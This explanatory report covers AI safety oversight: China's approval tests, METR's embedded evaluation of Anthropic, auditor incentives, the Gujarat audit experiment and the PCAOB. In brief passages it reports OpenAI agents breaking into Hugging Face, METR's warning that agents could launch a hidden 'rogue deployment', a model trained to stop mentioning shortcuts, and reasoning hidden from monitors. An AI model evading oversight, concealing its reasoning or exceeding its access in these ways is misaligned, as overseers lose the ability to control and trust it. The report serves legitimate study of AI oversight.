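China has gone further than the United States or Britain in making companies seek approval before they offer AI to the public. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office then reviews the application. The regulator publishes a list of services that pass.

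Companies can read much of the standard in advance. A technical document from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The company tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit is sensible because a company could otherwise pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

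China's system is clearer than the American framework, whose criteria remain secret. But many of the Chinese tests concern the model's output, including whether it contradicts "core socialist values". The state that sets this standard also controls the courts and most of the press, so if the regulator blocks a harmless model because its output criticised the government, no independent body can correct the decision. A Chinese company that is unfairly refused therefore has less chance of a fair hearing than Anthropic had in June.

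The measures also don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A similar filing rule probably wouldn't have covered the internal research model behind the OpenAI incident. China's system is best at controlling the output of public chatbots.

### What national institutes share

National institutes can save each other a lot of work by sharing methods. In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union but not China, formed an international network of AI safety institutes. For their first joint exercise, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so no member needed special access. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results. When a government's results differ from those of another government or a company, the cause may therefore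 be the method rather than a mistake.

Britain and the United States jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. Extending this cooperation to other countries is harder because each government needs the company's agreement to access an unreleased model, and a company that trusts the British government with a model may not trust other governments with it.

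Institutes also have reasons not to share the tests themselves. Stein and colleagues warn that test material can leak into a model's training data, so a good score may only mean that the model has seen the answers. An institute can safely publish the software that runs a test while keeping the questions private. It will share even less when a test draws on secret intelligence about how an enemy would build a weapon, or when the results reveal a weakness in its own country's networks.

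Export controls could now restrict cooperation between allies as well. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. A ban on foreign users like the one in June could shut out AISI's testers unless it exempted them. Britain and the United States could agree in advance to let each other's institutes keep testing a model while its release is on hold.

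## What auditors check and how much access they need

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in four days. An auditor's job is broader and includes finding out how a company trains its models, what its own staff use them for, and whether anyone there would act on a bad result. Most of that evidence is inside the company, so the audit's usefulness is limited by what the company lets the auditor see and publish.

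### One audit from start to finish

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included most of the steps of an audit. It was narrower than a full audit because METR examined Anthropic's own argument instead of building a separate case.

An audit starts with a scope. METR's audit covered the section on automated research and development (R&D), which deals with the danger of AI models doing more and more of the work of building better ones. The section's argument applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model (METR, 2026). A narrow scope lets a small team go into detail, but a good result then provides little evidence about the rest of the company.

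The auditor also needs a standard. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but nothing similar exists for this kind of risk, so METR asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. But a company can meet this standard by claiming very little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the ones the company picked.

The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR also drew on its own tests of Claude models and interviewed key employees, who may mention things that nobody wrote down.

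Before an auditor publishes a review, the company normally gets to correct factual errors in it. This is fair, but it can turn into a negotiation over the conclusion. In this case, Anthropic's report needed the larger correction, because METR's original review found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR published both versions of the review and explained the differences.

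A conclusion also needs an expiry date, or at least a list of events that would make it invalid. METR's review was already out of date as a guide to Anthropic's best model when METR published it in May 2026, because Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos model in April. A serious incident, or a change in how staff use a model, could also make a conclusion unsafe to rely on. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically checking things that change slowly, such as governance, reviewing the company again after a major release or incident, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

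### Models, organisations and laws

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Someone testing the model would ask how much it helps. Someone auditing the organisation would ask whether the testers had enough time, who saw their results, and whether that person could have delayed the launch. A lawyer checking compliance would ask whether the company had published the safety framework the law requires and followed it.

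A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others. It might fully comply with a weak framework. It might have a harmless model but a poor process, in which case the next model may not be harmless. Customers and journalists who hear that a company "passed an audit" should ask which of these the auditor checked.

Testing the finished model also leaves out the software around it. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had a better "harness", the software that lets a model act as an agent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

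Some risks arise before there is a finished model to test. Google's training penalty made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts, and the model behind most of the OpenAI incident was for internal use only. How much AI speeds up AI research depends on the company as well as the model. The same model could greatly speed up work at a company with plenty of computing power and good tools but make little difference at another, so an auditor has to study the company to measure the effect.

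METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information such as how staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

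METR published this finding before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incident wasn't quite what METR had described, since OpenAI had started the evaluation itself, but METR's concern was roughly right. Someone who had tested only public products would have had much less reason to worry. But METR couldn't make any of the four companies act on the finding.

### Four levels of assurance

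An audit deserves more confidence when the auditor had to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues use this idea to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says | The best of current practice, and their proposed baseline for frontier AI |
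| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | Nothing that could hide a deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

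At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm that a company's test results support what it says about a model. At AAL-2, the auditor would also look for important tests the company hadn't run, and check whether its managers had listened to the people who did the testing. The auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

The top levels are difficult because a company can remove evidence before an audit. Suppose a company has 10,000 records of its training runs and has falsified 1% of them. An auditor who can recognise a false record has about a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 300 at random. But if the company deletes those 100 records before the auditor arrives, the auditor won't find any false records even by checking all the rest.

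To find a training run missing from the company's records, the auditor needs a separate measure of what the company did. One possibility is hardware that keeps a tamper-proof log of its computation, so the auditor can check whether the training records account for all of it. Making this work across a frontier developer's data centres is still a research problem. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for such research, and the leading developers to pilot the results.

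Outsiders who hold a company's secrets also become targets for spies. METR (2026) reports two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a lot of METR's credits. Attacks in May included a failed attempt to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

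Companies can reduce this danger without refusing access. They could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, but if the company supplied the AI, the auditor would have to trust one of the systems under audit.

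### The terms for METR's team at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic went beyond document review by embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company couldn't publish all the evidence about its safety work, so it would show that evidence to outsiders who could publish their own conclusions.

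The most detailed account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic is a Japanese article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The six work under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR is kept out of their work.

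Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It argues that architectural details could leak because evaluators also work with other companies, and that these details usually have little bearing on risk. This is reasonable most of the time, but the details would matter a great deal if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because overseers rely on the written reasoning to see what a model is doing. Anthropic says it can share such details when they are relevant, with explicit internal approval.

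METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and what access it had.

METR's terms are the most generous of the three sets that Anthropic offers. Under the most restrictive set, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs to answer a narrow question and must approve publication. The middle set gives evaluators more information and the same right to publish as METR.

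Anthropic is working with other evaluators on more limited terms:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. For a pilot review of the February report, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.
- The consulting firm Accenture and its AI unit Faculty will test models and safeguards. Anthropic pays for this work directly, whereas it is discussing with METR and other nonprofits how they could fund some of their own.
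- Hugging Face is in early discussions about becoming an evaluator.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators. Its chief executive said in September that it would do the same as Anthropic, but it doesn't appear to have published terms in similar detail. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, which shows that OpenAI will cooperate after something has gone wrong, but not whether METR could see the monitoring logs on request during normal operations.

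### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk, but less often with its reasons. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and thought the company had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026), but later reviews were more critical.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's August claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July. But according to 春夏冬, they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked well. They also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

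This kind of agreement is worrying. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, each improvement in capability reduces the safety margin.

The unredacted report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and test the whole monitoring system by attacking it. They also wanted Anthropic to consider how AI could undermine the company's safety decisions.

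In November METR published two more assessments, both about automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The other assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff who worked on it estimated a speed-up of about a factor of two for improving models on well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's August report, which had a public and a private version. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too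 low, but said a true figure above two was plausible.

METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, which said only that the figure was below two. That wording was consistent with 1.97, but a reader might reasonably have guessed 1.3, and only someone with the private report could have pointed out the problem.

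### Whether embedding gives real oversight

Many people doubt Anthropic's approach. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether it will create meaningful oversight at all. METR earlier explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. METR now has much better access, but the company it examines still controls that access.

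Companies can withdraw the access they give auditors. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests frontier models, notes that companies give outsiders early access voluntarily. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR just when METR's findings become inconvenient. METR could publicise an expulsion, which would embarrass Anthropic, and this probably protects METR from being thrown out suddenly. The threat of publicity helps less if employees take longer to answer questions or stop inviting the evaluators to meetings. METR could complain publicly about that too, but it might let many small things pass if it wants to stay. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence.

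A team of six can't check everything. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing a single threat could take up to a dozen people, twice the size of the whole team. There is also a risk of common-cause failure, where one flaw undermines several checks at once, because the team may rely on Anthropic's own tools and results, and METR assessed all four developers in its spring report. METR would be hard to replace because few organisations can do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

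More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in September. It calls on every frontier company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with the level of access that only METR has now.

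Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The contact auditors need can therefore make them less independent, and regulators face the same tension between cooperating with a company and resisting capture.

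Anthropic's defence is that banks have had resident examiners for years. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But the history of bank supervision shows that financial independence alone is not enough. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks, even though the examiners didn't own shares in them.

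METR's criticisms so far are encouraging, but nobody has yet seen whether evaluators stay this critical after two years embedded in a company. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review without employee-like access, and under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything.

Even fully independent evaluators can't help if they don't know how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is scientifically premature. Companies don't usually make structured claims that somebody could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. Embedding evaluators might help them develop better methods, because they would see real failures instead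 of artificial ones. But other researchers can't improve on a method if they aren't allowed to see the evidence behind it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the October terms describe. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe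 without revealing what had been removed.

Anthropic may well be right that publishing the evidence would help its competitors, but that is no reason to refuse to show it to a public body in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full audit reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company declined because of the commercial risk. Byrne asked again in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), this time for a confidential copy, and gave the company until 11 December.

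## How auditors are chosen, paid and checked

METR takes no money from frontier developers, but most auditors that follow it will need paying clients. The six companies behind the December pledges will each hire an external auditor, and companies normally choose and pay the auditors they hire. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company whose faults it should be looking for.

### The conflict of interest

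Suppose an auditor has a $2 million contract that will almost certainly be renewed, but writing a critical report would halve the chance of renewal. The report then costs the auditor an expected $1 million. As with fines for developers, a penalty for leniency works only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds that amount. The penalty must exceed $20 million if leniency is discovered 5% of the time, but just over $2 million is enough if repeat checks raise the chance to 50%. Repeat checks matter because a $20 million fine would bankrupt many of the organisations that now test frontier models, and increasing a fine beyond what an auditor owns adds no deterrence.

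An auditor can be lenient without lying, for example by accepting a weak explanation or agreeing to a scope that leaves out the most worrying system. Brundage and colleagues think banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Nonprofits that charge nothing face a similar pressure if they depend on the company for access.

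In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. Frontier AI has so few developers that specialist auditors may struggle to stay below these thresholds unless they also work for other kinds of company. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees gets almost 17% of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%.

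### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit by a private firm that they hired themselves. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing a false report, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

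Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

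- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

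Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules. For soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

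The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to around 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Many of these auditors could tell the truth when the rules made it worthwhile, which counts against the view, in earlier research that Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

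Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the project, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

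The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Honest audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

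The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, since every plant under the new rules got all of it. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee without repeat checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will still cut corners.

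Gujarat has since made random assignment permanent. Software introduced in 2015 picks the auditor without input from the regulator or the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. If the parts of the reform depend on each other, a government that adopts only random assignment may get much less than the 80% improvement.

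AI auditors would be harder to check in this way. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a number, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control, even if neither is lenient. Repeat checks would work best on parts of an audit that have a clear answer, such as whether a saved version of the model gets the reported score, or whether the safety team saw a test result before the launch.

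### Why paying only for discovered faults can backfire

A government might instead pay auditors a bounty for each dangerous practice they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how this could drive good auditors out of the market.

In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Auditors choose to be thorough or cheap. In the main example, a thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a cheap one catches none, but being thorough costs one unit more than the auditor can earn back from clients. Companies can tell which kind of auditor they have, but the government can't.

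Many companies will then work safely under a thorough auditor and unsafely under a cheap one. The table shows what each auditor earns from such companies if the government pays 1.2 units.

| What the government pays for | Thorough auditor | Cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe company caught | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Every audit, unless the auditor misses unsafe work | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

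If auditors earn a bounty for catching companies that skip safety work, a thorough auditor deters the companies, finds nothing and loses money. It then does better by switching to cheaper, less thorough audits, and the companies go back to skipping safety work. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a thorough auditor still catches nobody and so never collects it.

Bova calls the alternative, in the second row, "Vigilant Incentives". The government pays all auditors but takes the money back from those that missed something they should have found. A thorough auditor now gets paid for preventing bad behaviour as well as for finding it. The payment must exceed:

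extra cost of thoroughness ÷ (1 − c²)

Here c is the chance that a cheap auditor catches an unsafe company. In the example c is zero, so anything above 1 is enough.

In the model, not every auditor becomes thorough, since auditors can grow complacent when companies behave well. Where the danger is small, the payments may slow down companies that society would prefer to let move quickly. The benefits are also weaker with ten AI companies than with the 50 in the main version, and the actual number of frontier AI companies is much closer to ten.

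The government must learn what the auditors missed, and this is the hardest condition to meet. Sometimes it would find out only from a disaster, and taking back a fee would do little to make up for the harm. Vigilant Incentives therefore need something like Gujarat's repeat checks. Gujarat's bonus also avoided the bounty problem, because auditors earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one.

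These objections don't apply to rewards for employees who report wrongdoing. Employees often come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas an auditor has to hire specialists and build tests before knowing whether there is anything to find.

### Who should choose and pay

A public body could assign AI auditors as Gujarat does, but a simple lottery might send a biologist to inspect network security. It would be better to draw at random from auditors qualified in each subject, and let a company object only for stated reasons, such as an auditor's work for a competitor. The random draw would also protect companies from a government that might otherwise send a hostile auditor to a developer it disliked.

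If auditors have to spend months learning how a company works, drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. An auditor with a three-year appointment that the company can't end early could write critical reports in the first two years without risking the third year's work.

Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, large business customers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. Insurers have good reason to want an accurate report, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about losses they have to cover, and might not pay to investigate a danger that their policies exclude.

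A levy to pay auditors could be small. A 0.1% levy on the $25 billion that the American AI industry earned in 2024 would have raised $25 million, enough to pay 100 people $250,000 each. However, the fund's managers would have to be independent of the developers, because the developers could otherwise capture every auditor through the fund.

Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. There is no evidence from AI yet. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further. The December pledges are likely to make the old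 arrangement more common instead.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation forces a company to change its auditor after a fixed period. A new auditor may expose what the old one overlooked, so leniency is more likely to be discovered. But Gujarat's three-year limit did little good by itself, because plants could replace one lenient auditor with another. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the SEC, the financial markets regulator, supported mandatory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it.

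Rotating auditors would work better for frontier AI if a public body chose the successor. Rotation would also be expensive, since each new team would have to learn the company's systems and get access to its secrets. Changing the lead auditor while keeping some of the technical staff would be a reasonable compromise.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company next year may go easy on it, and an auditor who has just left the company may be checking their own work. However, the field moves so fast that a two-year wait away from frontier research can leave someone's knowledge badly out of date.

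They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs on an audit that somebody else leads. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company, and others on the audit should disclose any they hold. Former employees may not be able to sell their shares quickly, because many frontier developers are private and buyers can be hard to find. To discourage a lead auditor from acting as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, the lead could be required to sign the findings personally. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that personal signatures have improved financial audits.

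### Accreditation and liability

Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent and independent enough to audit, and it should be revocable. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September called for independent assessments of AI companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord didn't define who could carry out the assessments or what counted as independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave this gap. State law has begun to fill it, with independence rules in Illinois and registration in California.

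Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, plus further qualifications for specialities such as biosecurity. India's environmental rules cover conflicts of interest in more detail, barring auditors from checking their own earlier work. They also require a public register and let the government ban an auditor for misconduct.

Certification does not guarantee honesty, since Gujarat's dishonest auditors were certified too. An exam can show that someone knows how to test a model, but not that they will publish a result that would lose them a client. Accreditation is most useful when the body that grants it also inspects finished audits and sometimes withdraws accreditation.

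Another way to discipline auditors is to let people who relied on a careless report sue. This could raise the penalty for leniency without a new regulator, and the injured party would help discover the failure. But damage from a frontier model could be thousands of times larger than the auditor's fee, so a sensible auditor might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Developers could also sue over an honest but damaging report.

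Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practices. They warn against protecting auditors so broadly that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm. A law could, for example, cap damages for honest mistakes at a multiple of the audit fee but leave them uncapped for auditors who knowingly hide a danger.

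### Enron and the auditor of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it. One of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's deals, and Andersen took him off the Enron work after Enron complained.

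Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked each other through peer review. That year Congress replaced this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects auditors and can punish them. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the reform mainly raised the chance that bad auditing is discovered and the penalty for it.

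Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether the PCAOB's inspections of auditors made investors trust company accounts more. If they did, share prices should have moved more when a company announced unexpectedly high or low profits. The inspections started at different times for different auditors, which let the researchers separate their effect from other changes. They found that the reaction to a given profit surprise grew by almost 20%. The effect wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, and it also appeared among companies with small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years.

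This is good evidence of greater confidence, but assurance also requires the confidence to be justified. Two of the three researchers had also held positions at the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an economic adviser. Other studies come closer to measuring the audits themselves. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection did better work, although countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more failings in auditors' checks of companies' internal controls, the auditors went on to issue more critical opinions.

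Together these studies suggest that inspections improved audits, but they don't show by how much or whether the gain was worth the cost. Gipper and colleagues quote critics who called the PCAOB's inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional", and others complain that it mostly produces paperwork. Auditors have also cheated. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Unannounced visits, like those by Gujarat's engineers, make this kind of cheating harder.

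A body that inspects auditors can itself become weaker. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported in August that the six largest firms had done better in inspections. The improvement could reflect better audits or gentler inspections, and an outsider can't tell which from the results alone. The same month, Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported that the board planned to close the office that represented investors. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Some of these changes may save money without doing harm, but they show how much the system depends on who runs the board.

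Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with standards approved by government and the freedom to pay more than the civil service. They would fund it from several sources, reserve a significant share of board seats for people outside AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint members, all to make capture harder. The body could also have a second team with the same access repeat some audits, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

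The PCAOB's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). A body that inspects AI auditors would probably cost much less, because it would have far fewer of them to inspect. But it would need to hire people who could otherwise be doing the audits.

### Too few auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist organisations and government institutes testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had roughly 20 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Strict independence rules could quickly leave few of these people eligible to audit.

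Suppose there are 300 qualified auditors. If 40% own shares in a developer, a ban on shareholders leaves 180. If a third of those 180 worked for a developer in the past two years, a cooling-off rule leaves 120. Six developers that each need a team of 15 use 90, and the remaining 30 can form only two teams to repeat other people's audits. If only ten of the 120 understand biological weapons, several companies will have to share the same experts, who may make the same mistakes at each one.

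A shortage of auditors weakens every other safeguard. If only two are available, assigning them at random achieves little, rotation only swaps one for the other, and a regulator will hesitate to ban either. Companies that must produce an audit by a certain date may accept a hurried one, and overworked auditors may supply it.

Better pay can attract more auditors. Gujarat's scheme offered nearly double the usual price and drew more auditors than it could use, even though it checked them more closely. But Gujarat had plenty of people who could measure pollution, whereas AI auditors compete with developers for staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the extra income. They also suggest letting large accounting firms work with small specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

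Governments could start by requiring only lead auditors to have no shares in the company and no recent job there. Other specialists could contribute if they disclose their ties, and the stricter rules could be extended to them as more people qualify. Repeat checks should start right away, because an auditor with a conflict of interest is less dangerous if somebody else is likely to look at the same evidence.

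## What academics and other independent researchers add

Academics and other independent researchers invent tests that other overseers use, find faults that nobody asked them to look for, summarise the evidence for governments, and train people whom companies, regulators and auditors later hire. The rest of the system relies on this work, but researchers can't force a developer to do anything, so the value of their findings depends on who acts on them.

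SWE-bench is a good example of an academic test that others adopted. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published it in 2023. It measures how many of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects a model can fix, and the best model at the time solved about 2%. Companies began to advertise their scores, and OpenAI also used the test in its safety framework to track how well its models could work on their own. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers check a large sample of the tasks and threw out about two-thirds of that sample because the instructions were too vague or the grading could reject a correct solution. Tests from outside researchers can have serious faults too, but anyone can check a published test for them.

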